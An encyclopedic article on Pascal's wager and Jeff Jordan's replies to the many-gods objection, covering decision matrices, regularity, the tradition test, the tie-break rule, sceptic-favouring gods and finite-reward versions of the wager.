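# Jeff Jordan's replies to the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

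## Pascal's wager and the objection from many gods

Pascal's wager is a prudential argument for believing in God, which means that it appeals to the benefits of belief rather than to evidence that God exists. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and a founder of probability theory, argued that belief is the best bet for someone who cannot tell whether God exists, because the believer gains endless happiness if God exists and loses little if he does not. The best-known difficulty for the wager is the many-gods objection. Pascal considered only two possibilities, one god or none, but people worship other gods, and philosophers can imagine any number more, who might give the same happiness on other terms. The American philosopher Jeff Jordan defended the wager against this objection in a series of works beginning in 1991.

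### The wager as a decision matrix

Pascal's wager survives as an unfinished fragment of his *Pensées*, the notes he left at his death. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek finds four arguments in the fragment. Philosophers who speak of "the wager" usually mean the third.

A decision matrix lays out the argument. The rows are the options, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the value, or utility, of the outcome. The finite numbers are only illustrative.

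| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | 100 |
| Do not believe | 200 | 200 |

The unbeliever has an ordinary life worth 200 units, which ends at death. The believer gives up some pleasures for religion, so if God does not exist, the believer's life is worth only 100. If God exists, the believer receives salvation. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, explains that its value should be infinite because the afterlife has no last moment and each moment is as happy as the one before, so the total grows without limit. "Believe" is shorthand here for trying to become a believer. Pascal knew that nobody can believe on command, and he advised the doubter to act like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed.

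We compare the rows by their expected utility. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each state of the world by the value of the outcome in that state, then add the results. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs a dollar and pays three dollars on heads. The bettor ends up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the bet has an expected value of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1), or fifty cents. Declining has an expected value of zero. Under the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, one should take the bet.

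Now let the probability of God's existence be one in a million. Unbelief is worth 200 whatever happens. Belief is worth

0.000001 × ∞ + 0.999999 × 100 = ∞.

Two rules for calculating with infinity produce this result. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity, and so is infinity plus or minus any finite number. If the prize were finite and the chance of winning it were one in a million, salvation would have to be worth a little over 100 million units for belief to have the higher expected value in this matrix. At one chance in a billion, it would have to be worth about a thousand times more. For every probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough, and an infinite prize is large enough for all of them. This is why Pascal could ignore how likely God's existence is, and why raising the burden of a religious life from 100 units to 100,000 would not change the result.

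Zero is the only probability of God's existence that stops the argument. By the usual convention, infinity times zero is zero, so for someone who is certain that there is no God, the infinite prize adds nothing to the expected value of belief, which is then 100, compared with 200 for unbelief. Much of the later dispute is about who may assign a probability of zero, and to what.

### A second god

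The column headed "God does not exist" covers every case in which Pascal's God does not exist, whether there is no god at all or some other god. The many-gods objection changes the matrix only by splitting this column, and one extra god is enough to show the effect. Suppose god A saves only the followers of A, and god B saves only the followers of B. A has a probability of 0.1, and B has a probability of 0.000000001.

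| | A exists (0.1) | B exists (0.000000001) | Neither exists (0.899999999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | ∞ | 100 | 100 |
| Follow B | 100 | ∞ | 100 |
| Follow neither | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The sums are:

- Follow A: 0.1 × ∞ + 0.000000001 × 100 + 0.899999999 × 100 = ∞
- Follow B: 0.1 × 100 + 0.000000001 × ∞ + 0.899999999 × 100 = ∞
- Follow neither: 200

Suppose god A has a probability of about one in ten and god B about one in a billion. If both offer an infinite reward, the two bets have the same expected value, even though A is a hundred million times as probable as B. If salvation were instead worth a quadrillion units, following A would be worth about a hundred trillion and following B about a million, so A would clearly be the better bet. An infinite reward lets Pascal disregard how improbable his God might be, but it also makes a far-fetched god as good a bet as a plausible one.

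*Pascal's Wager about God*, Paul Saka's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a harsher version of the matrix, in which each god punishes the other's worshippers for ever. Each religious bet then carries a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss, so its expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The calculation still doesn't help the wagerer choose between the gods.

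In his notes to the Stanford entry, Hájek observes that a rival does this damage only if it offers an infinite reward, since otherwise a god who offers one is the better bet, and only if the terms of the rewards exclude each other. If A and B would each accept the other's followers, it would not matter which of them one chose. The source of the reward need not be a god. A machine that produced infinite pleasure, whatever its users believed, would also upset the calculation.

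Unbelief still comes last in the table. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan (2018) draws up a similar matrix with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. He points out that non-belief is imprudent on this matrix, even though the matrix cannot settle which religion to adopt. To defend unbelief, a critic has to add either a sceptic-favouring god, who rewards those who withhold belief but not believers, or an all-accepting god, who rewards everyone.

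Infinite values cause a related problem even if there is only one possible god. Antony Duff in 1986, and later Hájek, considered a person who tosses a coin and takes up religion only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as outright belief. Going out for a hamburger also has the same expected utility, provided there is a small chance that the diner ends up religious anyway. Several defenders of the wager, including Jordan, have therefore added a tie-break rule that, among options with infinite expected utility, one should prefer the option most likely to bring the infinite reward.

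### From the imam to the sidewalk god

The French philosopher Denis Diderot raised the objection in the eighteenth century, when he remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. His example came from an existing religion, since Islam had millions of adherents and its own account of paradise. The Stanford entry dates Diderot's remark to 1746, the year of his *Pensées philosophiques*, while Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, places it in paragraph 59 of the "Additions" to that book. Pasternack also credits Voltaire with a version of the objection. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), J. L. Mackie named more candidates, suggesting that the church that saves might turn out to be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Hájek doubts that Kali and Odin belong on the list, since neither seems to promise an infinite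 reward.

By then other philosophers had begun inventing hypothetical gods. In 1966 James Cargile proposed, for each real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to doing anything else. Richard Gale introduced the sidewalk god in 1991. In Pasternack's account, this god wants people to step on every third crack in the pavement. Duncan (2008), in his review of Jordan's *Pascal's Wager*, describes a version who saves those who refuse to step on cracks at all, and also mentions a cockroach god who favours people who avoid treading on cockroaches. Robert Anderson proposed a god who rewards only those who prefer Chardonnay to every other wine. Saka took from a book by the comedian Ellen DeGeneres a god who punishes people in proportion to the number of insects they have killed. In conversation, he and Pasternack came up with a god who insists on purple slippers indoors.

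These gods were invented to make a philosophical point and have no believers or evidence behind them. Jordan at first called such hypotheses "cooked-up" and later preferred "philosophers' fictions". Nobody takes the Chardonnay god seriously, but if he has any probability above zero, preferring Chardonnay has the same infinite expected utility as going to Mass. Since a philosopher can invent a god to reward any conduct, including the opposite of what some other god demands, the wager would support every course of action equally.

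### Possible gods and actual religions

Gale's sidewalk god belongs to the possibilist form of the objection, which counts every conceivable god, while Diderot's imam belongs to the actualist form, which counts only the gods of real religions. Jordan drew a similar distinction. In a review of the collection *Gambling on God*, Golding (1996) reports that Jordan's chapter distinguishes three versions of the objection. The first two, which Golding thinks amount to the same challenge, rest on the endless number of merely possible gods. The third concerns gods whose existence has some probability, such as the God of Judaism and the God of Islam.

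The actualist form of the objection relies on a weak assumption, since anyone who gives Christianity some chance of being true will find it hard to give Islam none, and one such rival is enough to produce the tie. But it also supports a weaker conclusion. The list of real religions is fairly short, and if each reserves the infinite reward for believers, the religions tie with one another and unbelief still ranks below them all.

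A critic could do much more with the possibilist form, since it can supply a god for any purpose, including one who rewards atheists, but it needs an extra premise. In his 1998 article, Jordan splits the objection into two claims, that there are innumerably many logically possible deities and that each has some probability above zero of rewarding its devotees infinitely. The second claim does not follow from the first. Describing the sidewalk god without contradiction shows that he is possible, but the matrix requires a probability. To get from one to the other, the critic needs regularity, the principle that every proposition which could be true should get a probability above zero. Jordan states this as his proposition (A). Duncan describes the thought behind it, that only logical contradictions deserve a probability of zero, as commonly held.

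Regularity also has some appeal for defenders of the wager, because it lets them argue that an unbeliever should give God some probability simply because God's existence is possible. But the same principle gives the sidewalk god a positive probability. To exclude the sidewalk god, a Pascalian needs another reason for giving God a positive probability, one that does not apply to the invented gods.

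Cargile's gods expose a technical limit on the principle. Suppose that at most one of them can exist. Their probabilities then cannot add up to more than one, so at most one god can have a probability above a half, and at most ninety-nine can have a probability above a hundredth. The same reasoning with smaller fractions shows that the gods with positive probability can be arranged in a numbered list, but Cargile has a god for each real number, and there are too many real numbers for such a list. Most of his gods must therefore have a probability of zero, unless one admits infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. It is unclear whether infinity times an infinitesimal is infinite, so gods with infinitesimal probabilities may pose no threat to the wager. This does little to help Pascal, because the objection needs only one invented god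 with an ordinary positive probability, however small.

Jordan answers the two forms of the objection separately. He rejects regularity, the principle that every possibility has a probability above zero, so he can give the possibilist's invented gods a probability of zero. He concedes to the actualist that several religions remain options, but argues that belief is still a better bet than unbelief.

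### Jordan's writings on the wager

Jordan was born in Wichita, Kansas, in 1959 and taught at the University of Delaware from 1990. According to the University of Delaware's *In Memoriam Jeff J Jordan*, he worked mainly on pragmatic reasons for belief and on the problem of evil, and he died on 14 February 2025. In 2012, Pasternack counted about ten books and articles by Jordan on the wager. Six works, from 1991 to 2018, show how his thinking developed.

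"The Many-Gods Objection and Pascal's Wager" (*International Philosophical Quarterly*, 1991) introduced the main reply, which is to dismiss the gods who are merely possible and choose among the rest by probability. In *Pascal's Wager and the Problem of Infinite Utilities*, Jordan (1993) addressed the wider problem of infinite values and proposed what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a run-off, in which one uses evidence to choose among options that prudence leaves tied.

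Jordan's 1994 chapter, "The Many Gods Objection", appeared in *Gambling on God*, a collection he edited. Saka calls it a restatement of the 1991 article, but Golding noticed that Jordan had retreated from picking out the most probable god to an ecumenical wager, the conclusion that one should hold some religious belief, without saying which. Pasternack finds that conclusion in the 1991 article too, so Jordan probably changed only his emphasis.

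In the 1998 article, Jordan stated regularity as an explicit principle in order to reject it. He then advised defenders of the wager to give up infinite utilities and argue from a very large finite reward instead. His book *Pascal's Wager: Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* (2006) brought together the earlier replies. It also defended a second argument, taken from the American philosopher William James, that rests on the benefits of religious belief in this life. Jordan returned to James in a 2018 chapter, "The Wager and William James". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the chapter for its discussion of Pascal's closing claim that the believer already gains before death.

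## Jordan's case for giving invented gods zero probability

Jordan argues that nobody has to include invented gods in the decision matrix. Pasternack finds the core of this argument in Jordan's 1991 article, 1994 chapter and 2006 book. Its steps are as follows.

1. The fact that a god is logically possible does not give that god a probability above zero.
2. Invented gods have nothing in their favour except that they are logically possible.
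3. One may give a probability of zero to any hypothesis that has nothing else in its favour.
4. A god with a probability of zero adds nothing to the expected utility of any option, because zero times infinity is zero.

It follows that one may leave the invented gods out.

The step from premise 1 to premise 3 needs scrutiny. Even if a god's possibility doesn't guarantee him a positive probability, what probability to give him remains open, and a person who has no idea whether he exists has not thereby given him zero. According to Golding, the 1994 chapter inferred directly that because the mere possibility of a god does not imply any probability that he exists, belief in him has an expected value of zero. Golding thought the point debatable but respectable.

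### Regularity and the Dutch book

Premise 1 denies regularity, the principle that every possibility has some probability above zero. Jordan argued against regularity in 1998 with an example in which opening an umbrella carries a remote chance of infinite harm, and so does getting caught in the rain without one. Both options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so a person leaving the house has no reason to prefer either. A philosopher can invent a similar story about any decision. Jordan was answering Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, who had challenged the wager with an invented theology that sends theists to perdition and atheists to paradise. He replied that this problem is not specific to the wager but arises whenever regularity is combined with infinite utilities, so avoiding it requires rejecting one or the other.

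Regularity has a good argument behind it, though. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after one learns some evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

If the prior probability P(H) is zero, the posterior probability is zero whatever the evidence. So someone who gives the sidewalk god zero probability could never come to believe in him, even after enough miracles to convince someone who had given him one chance in a trillion.

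Jordan discusses another drawback, which is exposure to a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person regards as fair but that leave her open to a loss with no chance of a gain. Suppose she is certain, with a probability of exactly one, that there is no sidewalk god. She will then think a dollar is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is no such god. If she is right, she gets her dollar back, and if she is wrong, she loses it. Jordan describes this as a net loss whatever happens, which is too strong. A guaranteed loss arises only when someone's probabilities are inconsistent, for example if she gives heads and tails 0.6 each.

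Jordan thinks this drawback is acceptable because only a nearly omniscient bookie could exploit it. That is reasonable for bets with human bookies, but less reassuring in the wager, where the stake is an eternity instead of a dollar and the loss doesn't depend on what any bookie knows.

### The coin, the conjecture and Jones's parents

People who bet on a coin toss consider only heads and tails. The coin could also land on its edge, or even stay in mid-air, but Jordan says in the 2006 book that one "quite properly neglects these possibilities".

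A possibility can be small enough to neglect and still have a probability above zero. The dollar bet that pays three dollars on heads is worth 50 cents if heads and tails are the only outcomes. If the coin has one chance in ten thousand of landing on its edge, and the bettor loses when it does, the bet is worth 49.985 cents, a difference small enough to ignore. But if anyone who bets on the edge wins infinite happiness when it comes up, the edge becomes the best bet, because one ten-thousandth of infinity is still infinity. The edge was negligible in the first case because little depended on it, but the critic of Pascal's wager argues that an infinite reward may depend on the sidewalk god.

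The coin that stays in mid-air is closer to what Jordan needs, since a sensible person might give it zero probability. As Pasternack notes, though, we rely on beliefs about gravity and momentum in that case. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what gods there are, and Pascal introduced the wager by remarking that reason can settle nothing here.

Jordan's mathematical example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its objective probability is one or zero. A mathematician who doesn't know which may still reasonably give it a probability in between. The example is still current, since Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the statement as a conjecture in December 2026. The AI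 model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, in which the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors each, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026).

Goldbach's conjecture shows that a reasonable degree of belief can differ from the objective probability, but not in the direction Jordan needs. The mathematician gives a positive probability to something that may be impossible, whereas Jordan wants to justify giving zero probability to something possible. Duncan uses the same example to argue for caution. He suspects that a morally perfect god who saves people only if they hold certain beliefs is a contradiction in terms, but because he can't be sure, he gives such gods a small probability.

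A better example is the proposition that Jones had parents. It is logically possible that she had none, but Jordan thinks it would be unreasonable for her to give the proposition a probability below one. In "A Defence of Common Sense", the English philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to know with certainty, among other things, that he had a body and that the earth had existed for many years before his birth. Jordan thinks it would not be irrational to give each of these propositions a probability of one and its denial zero, and if he is right, regularity is false.

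People may not be quite that certain. Someone could offer Jones a penny on the condition that she will suffer forever if she had no parents. If she assigns a probability of exactly one to having had parents, she should take the penny. I suspect most people would refuse it, which suggests that their probability is very close to one but not exactly one.

Even if she is completely certain, her certainty comes from overwhelming evidence against the alternative, namely everything she knows about how human beings come into the world. For the invented gods, there is only a lack of evidence in their favour. Jordan can answer that many people are as sure that no god cares about Chardonnay as they are that they have a body, and that if Moore is allowed his certainties, so are they. But then the zero probability depends on how sure those people feel, and a critic will ask what entitles them to that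 certainty.

### The tradition test

Under Jordan's tradition test, a religious hypothesis deserves weight if a living tradition backs it, which means that generations of inquirers have examined it. He calls hypotheses without that backing "maximally implausible". He argues that earlier generations' judgments count because those people were our epistemic peers, about as well placed to judge as we are. The test depends only on whether people have examined a hypothesis, so in principle an atheist could apply it without accepting any doctrine.

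Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, attacked this restriction because he considers it prejudice to dismiss a hypothesis for being new or made up. The appeal to peers also helps the other side, since a philosopher who proposes the cockroach god today is a peer too. A defender of Jordan could reply that this philosopher doesn't believe in the cockroach god, and that a suggestion nobody means seriously is poor evidence. That is a good reason to assign a very low probability, but Jordan needs the probability to be zero because the reward at stake is infinite.

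Saka and Pasternack also object that Jordan's test fails for the first generation of any religion. The earliest Christians, Muslims and Zoroastrians had no tradition behind them, so by his test they should have dismissed the beliefs that later became traditional. By Bayes' theorem, if they had given those beliefs zero probability, no later evidence could have raised it. Jordan's 1998 wording could avoid this objection. It assigns zero probability to a theology only if no credible evidence of any kind supports it, and the first Christians could have cited the testimony of people they trusted. But if other evidence counts, a lack of tradition is no longer enough to exclude a god.

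Pasternack's main criticism concerns the word "peers". Intellectual peers have similar abilities to draw distinctions and assess arguments, while epistemic peers also share a body of knowledge. Thomas Aquinas and Isaac Newton may have been intellectual peers, but they were not epistemic peers, because Newton knew about the work of Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo. Pasternack argues that Newton's principle of inertia blocks Aquinas's argument that all motion must trace back to a first mover. People also believed for centuries that demons spread disease. Pasternack thinks tradition's approval carries little weight because so many traditional beliefs have turned out to be false.

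Jordan does speak of a *living* tradition, and Christianity and Islam have had learned adherents both before and since Newton, which softens Pasternack's criticism. Still, although surviving an examination may raise a hypothesis's probability, it is hard to see why the probability of an unexamined hypothesis should drop to zero, since it has not failed any examination.

### Live options

In 1998 Jordan also drew on the idea of a live option. He defines a live hypothesis as one that a person could adopt without widespread changes to her other beliefs. He says that becoming a theist is live for many people but becoming a Druid is not. He counts such changes as a disadvantage, so that if prudence supports two alternatives about equally, a person should adopt the one that requires less revision.

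Jordan needed a reason to rule out invented gods because Mougin and Sober, and the philosopher Graham Oppy, had pointed out that someone whom the wager dislodges from ordinary atheism could either become a theist or remain an atheist and adopt the theology on which atheists go to paradise. Jordan replies that theism is live for most people and the other theology is not. He concedes that it may be live for some, and says that no argument persuades people who reject its presuppositions.

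Whether Jordan's readers could join a religion is a different test from the tradition test. He excludes the Druids' religion, which was real, because his readers could hardly join it, but a present-day Druid would exclude different religions. The burden of changing one's beliefs is also finite, so it can break a tie but cannot lower the expected utility of a bet on an infinite reward.

Golding had already identified a more basic problem in 1996, when he criticised two other contributors to *Gambling on God*, Thomas Morris and Philip Quinn. Golding wrote that which options are live is a separate question from which possible states of affairs matter to the wager. If nobody could become a Druid, we may delete the row "become a Druid" from the matrix, but the column in which the Druids are right remains. The distinction matters most for a god who rewards sceptics, because nobody has to believe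 in him to receive the reward, and unbelief is a live option for everyone the wager addresses.

Jordan could reply that a person also gives no credence to a dead hypothesis, which would remove the column too. Duncan objects to this use of live options in Jordan's 2018 chapter. Duncan defines the epistemic probability of a proposition as the degree to which a person's evidence supports it. A person who has any evidence for a proposition ought therefore to give it a probability above zero, even if she declares that it is not a live option for her. Under this rule, Jordan can dismiss the Chardonnay god if there really is no evidence for that god, but he can't dismiss a god for whom a critic can offer even a weak argument.

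### Could an atheist set God at zero?

In his 1998 list of the wager's possible audience, Jordan calls a person who gives God a probability of zero "the nonsensical atheist". Yet he allows the believer to give the sidewalk god a probability of zero. If a lack of credible evidence justifies that, an atheist who finds no credible evidence for God can use premise 3 against the wager.

Oppy says in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* that atheists and agnostics typically think they have hardly any more reason to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternative deities. Hájek and Jackson note in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that assigning God zero probability may seem dogmatic, since our evidence against God could hardly be that decisive. The same worry applies to assigning the Chardonnay god zero probability, though fewer people will feel it.

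Jordan uses the tradition test to separate belief in God from belief in invented gods, since generations have examined belief in God. But Pasternack points out that this will carry little weight with atheists and agnostics, the people the wager is supposed to persuade. He later suggested, in *The Wager as Decision under Ignorance* (2018), that the usual filters may remove atheism from the matrix along with the invented gods. The wager could then no longer show that belief is a better bet than atheism.

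### Other ways to narrow the field

In 2012 Pasternack looked for filters that an unbeliever could accept, because they come from the wager's own structure. He proposed four:

- **Stability:** a god must treat everyone who makes the same choice alike. Nobody can fill in the cells for a trickster such as the Norse god Loki.
- **Outcome Plurality:** the outcome must depend on the choice. Betting on a god who saves everyone gains nothing.
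- **Anti-Skepticism:** a wagerer cannot sensibly choose a hypothesis that undermines the reasoning she used to choose it.
- **Practical Reason:** she cannot sensibly choose a hypothesis that conflicts with what practical reasoning presupposes. Pasternack takes from Immanuel Kant the view that this includes a just universe, in which happiness matches moral worth.

The god who insists on purple slippers shows how the Anti-Skepticism constraint works. Suppose this god is just, and wearing purple slippers indoors really is the most important duty in life. Then the wagerer has been badly wrong about what matters. But she filled in the matrix using her sense of what matters, including her view that endless joy is worth having. If she accepts the slipper god, she loses her reason to trust the calculation that led her to him. If slippers are instead as trivial as they seem, the god hands out eternal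 joy and misery for no good reason, and the Practical Reason constraint excludes him.

But the wagerer doesn't have to accept any of this. She can think there is a tiny chance that the slipper god exists, keep trusting her own values, and put on the slippers to be safe. Pasternack's constraints are reasons not to adopt a hypothesis, and he doesn't claim they reduce its probability to zero. In Golding's terms, they remove a row but leave the column. Pasternack also acknowledges that Kant's account of practical reason has rivals, and he presents the constraints as a way of gradually weakening the objection, one class of gods at a time.

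In 2020, the philosopher Samuel Lebens argued that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion when they face the wager. His main example is a Jew with deep roots in a Jewish community, for whom conversion to Christianity is unthinkable. She can examine Christianity in a philosophy seminar, where every possibility is open, but she need not treat it as a possible way to live unless the evidence for it is overwhelming. Her wager is between Jewish observance and a secular life. A Muslim or a Christian with similar roots would face a different wager, so the argument supports a different religion for each of them.

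Lebens defends the conduct of a person who ignores the other religions. He does not need to claim that they have zero probability, so he avoids the dispute over regularity. But if Christianity has some chance of being true and saves only Christians, her matrix still leaves out an infinite reward, however good her reasons for not pursuing it.

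## Jordan's replies when several religions remain

Even if Jordan is right that a wagerer may leave out invented gods, Christianity and Islam stay in the decision matrix because each has a living tradition behind it. If both promise an infinite reward, betting on either has the same infinite expected value. Jordan therefore needs another way to choose between them. He also has to show that unbelief does not have infinite expected value too.

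### The tie-break rule

Duncan uses two lottery tickets to show why the tie is suspicious. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. SAFE BET wins if the marble drawn is black, and LONG SHOT wins if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, anyone would take SAFE BET. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet SAFE BET is plainly the better ticket. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, make the same point with two equally happy heavens. The chance of getting in is 0.000001 for one and 0.999999 for the other, and anyone who fails is annihilated.

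The tie-break rule gives the sensible answer because it favours the option most likely to bring the infinite reward. Duncan credits the rule to the philosopher George Schlesinger's chapter in *Gambling on God* and to Jordan's 2006 book, but Golding finds it already in Jordan's 1991 article. The run-off in the 1993 article works in much the same way.

Golding distrusts the rule. He asks why anyone should rely on expected utility to compare infinite rewards with finite ones if it doesn't rank a likely infinite reward above an unlikely one. The wagerer seems to override the calculation only where it doesn't help Pascal. A defender can answer that any theory of choice has to rank SAFE BET above LONG SHOT, whatever it implies about God.

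Jackson and Rogers give another case that is harder for the tie-break rule. They compare an eternity of ecstasy with an eternity of moderate happiness. Both add up to infinity, but ecstasy is obviously preferable. Because the rule depends only on probability, it would favour the moderate heaven if that heaven were very slightly more probable. This could matter to a wagerer choosing among religions, since they describe different paradises.

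### The ecumenical wager and the all-accepting god

Jordan's 1994 ecumenical wager did not use the tie-break rule, because it recommended only being a theist of some kind. It assumed that unbelief offers no chance of an infinite reward. Jordan defended this assumption in a note, saying that most people, if not all, see no reason to think that atheism or agnosticism could bring such a reward.

Golding disagreed. People who give the traditional God some probability usually think he is perfectly good, and many think he is all-forgiving, so they should allow some chance that he admits at least some atheists to heaven. The all-accepting god, who admits everyone, is a more serious rival than the sidewalk god because the case for him starts from what theists already believe about God.

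The table shows how a sceptic-favouring god, who rewards only unbelievers, affects the wager. The probabilities are illustrative, and *s* is the probability that this god exists. The remaining probability is the chance that there is no infinite reward.

| | Christian-favouring god (0.01) | Muslim-favouring god (0.005) | All-accepting god (0.02) | Sceptic-favouring god (*s*) | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
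| Christianity | ∞ | finite | ∞ | finite | 0.03 |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | ∞ | finite | 0.025 |
| Unbelief | finite | finite | ∞ | ∞ | 0.02 + *s* |

Suppose first that *s* is zero. Without the tie-break rule, the all-accepting god defeats the ecumenical wager because he gives unbelief an infinite expected utility too. With the rule, Christianity comes first, Islam second and unbelief last. The all-accepting god cannot change this order because he adds 0.02 to every row. Duncan accepts this answer on the wagerer's behalf. Jordan therefore needs the tie-break rule even for his modest 1994 conclusion.

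But the rule can require large sacrifices because of a very unlikely possibility. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that God saves everyone and think there is one chance in a million that he saves only Christians. If no other possibility favours unbelief, the rule implies that she should become a Christian, no matter how much she would have to give up in this life.

Unbelief offers a better chance of the reward than Islam once *s* exceeds 0.005, and a better chance than Christianity once *s* exceeds 0.01. If *s* is 0.007, the chances are 0.03 for Christianity, 0.025 for Islam and 0.027 for unbelief. Christianity is still the best bet, but an unbeliever who converted to Islam would lower her chance of the reward. The ecumenical wager is therefore safe advice only if every religion on the list is more probable than the sceptic-favouring god.

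### A god who prefers sceptics

Jordan traces the sceptic-favouring god to an 1898 essay on Pascal by the English critic Leslie Stephen. Mackie and the American philosopher Michael Martin used this god against the wager in the 1980s. Duncan finds a similar thought in David Hume's *Dialogues*, where Hume writes that if God took offence at human follies, only philosophical sceptics would be entitled to his indulgence. Jackson and Rogers recall a version by Mougin and Sober in which sceptics benefit from undiscovered laws of nature rather than from a god's favour.

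Duncan distinguishes an ambitious and a modest form of the many-gods objection. In the ambitious form, the critic claims that any probability above zero for a sceptic-favouring god defeats the wager. Duncan thinks this fails because the size of the probability matters, which is also why SAFE BET is better than LONG SHOT. In the modest form, the critic claims only that nobody can show a Christian-favouring god to be more likely than a sceptic-favouring one. That would be enough to leave the wager inconclusive.

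In his 2006 book Jordan classed the sceptic-favouring god with the invented gods and gave him a probability of zero. Duncan objected in 2008 that there is some case for this god, unlike the sidewalk god, since a deity who gave people reason might well approve of those who used it carefully and declined to believe without good evidence.

Duncan starts his fuller 2018 argument by granting the Christian-favouring god an advantage, since the New Testament supports that god and no scripture supports his rival. Duncan considers this extremely weak evidence at best, partly because the Gospels contradict one another in places and were written decades after the events they describe. But under the tie-break rule even a slight advantage would decide between the two gods, so he looks for something to offset it.

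Duncan thinks a morally perfect god would not make salvation depend on belief. The American philosopher Philip Quinn had replied to this kind of complaint that nobody deserves infinite happiness, so God wrongs no one by withholding it. In response, Duncan imagines a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children deserved candy, but the teacher has still acted wrongly. Duncan concludes that both exclusive gods have probabilities well below one per cent.

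The wager addresses people who lack sufficient evidence for God, which makes the sceptic-favouring god slightly more probable. It would be strange for a good god to withhold the evidence and then save only those who believed anyway. Duncan thinks it would be slightly less strange for such a god to save those who respected the lack of evidence. This moral advantage counts against the scriptural one, and he doubts that anyone can judge differences of a thousandth of a percentage point well enough to say which god is more likely.

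The small probabilities support this argument less than Duncan suggests, because what matters is their ratio. Two tickets in a lottery of a hundred million are a better bet than one, although the chances differ by only one in a hundred million. If the scriptural evidence made the Christian-favouring god fifty times as likely as his rival, and the moral consideration then halved that advantage, he would still be twenty-five times as likely. Duncan therefore needs the moral consideration to be about as strong as the scriptural evidence, and a reader with a higher opinion of the Gospels will deny that it is. But that reader is now weighing the evidence for Christianity, which Pascal's infinite reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

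Duncan argues that a god who saves every theist loses most of the scriptural support, because scriptures usually promise favour to those who accept them, not to theists in general. Such a god might otherwise seem to suit Jordan's ecumenical wager better than one who saves only Christians, since he is less arbitrary. Dropping the assumption that God is morally perfect would remove the moral objection to a god who favours Christians, but he would then no longer be the God of the New Testament and would lose its support.

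### Religions without a god

Saka raised a different difficulty in 2001. Even if only traditional and sincerely held religions count, Buddhism does, and a Buddhist need not believe in God. If Buddhism offers a good as great as the Christian heaven, then some atheists can attain a good that great through an established religion, and the wager is no longer an argument for theism.

In *On Joining the Ranks of the Faithful* (2008), Jordan replies to critics who use only actual religions that their objection does not help the naturalist, who thinks there is no supernatural reality. He argues that without the god who favours sceptics, the unbeliever's infinite payoff becomes finite. He adds that the benefits of non-Western religions would not help the naturalist either. This is a fair defence of religion against irreligion, but it does not answer Saka, who complained that the wager fails to support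 belief in *God*.

Buddhists also have a wager. Finnigan, in *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager* (2024), reconstructs it from the *Apaṇṇaka Sutta*, a discourse that preserves teachings from around 400 BCE. In it, the Buddha addresses villagers who cannot tell whether karma and rebirth are real. Those who accept them can expect to behave well, which brings the respect of the wise now and a happy rebirth if the doctrine is true. Those who deny them can expect to behave badly, which brings censure now and perhaps a rebirth in hell. Accepting the doctrine is better whether or not it is true, so the villagers need not estimate its probability. Finnigan does not think the argument makes acceptance rationally required.

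Finnigan finds no use of infinite value in the Buddha's wager, so the wager does not itself offer an infinite good to rival the Christian heaven. Nirvana, the final release from rebirth, is a better candidate if a wagerer counts it as infinitely good. The sutta does show that a living tradition can hold that conduct and beliefs about karma greatly affect a person's future life, with no role for belief in God. Jordan can include Buddhism in the ecumenical wager only by changing the wager's conclusion from "be a theist" to "be religious".

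### A very large finite reward

When Jordan advised Pascalians in 1998 to give up infinite utilities, he relied on a point from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Standard decision theory includes an axiom called monotonicity, which says that of two gambles with the same prizes, one should prefer the gamble with the better chance of the better prize. This axiom makes SAFE BET the right choice. But if the better prize is infinite, both gambles have the same expected utility, and the rule of maximizing expected utility requires indifference between them, so a person has to break either the axiom or the rule.

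A Pascalian could abandon the standard theory, but its axioms are the main reason for maximising expected utility. The law of large numbers doesn't justify doing so here, because it applies to repeated bets. A gambler who makes the same bet thousands of times can expect average winnings close to the expected value, but a person wagers on God only once.

If salvation is instead worth a billion units, then in the earlier example, with *s* at zero, Christianity is worth about 30 million units, Islam 25 million and unbelief 20 million. Probabilities now affect the ranking without a tie-break rule, and a better heaven can make up for a lower chance of reaching it. Jordan no longer needs to give every invented god a probability of zero. If the sidewalk god has one chance in a trillion of existing, his billion units add only a thousandth of a unit to the value of avoiding cracks, so the wagerer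 can ignore him unless he offers a far larger reward.

The disadvantage of the finite wager is that it no longer works for every probability above zero. Jordan considers the "convinced atheist", who gives God's existence a probability above zero but below one half. He thinks the finite wager could persuade the upper third of this group and some of the middle third, but not the bottom third.

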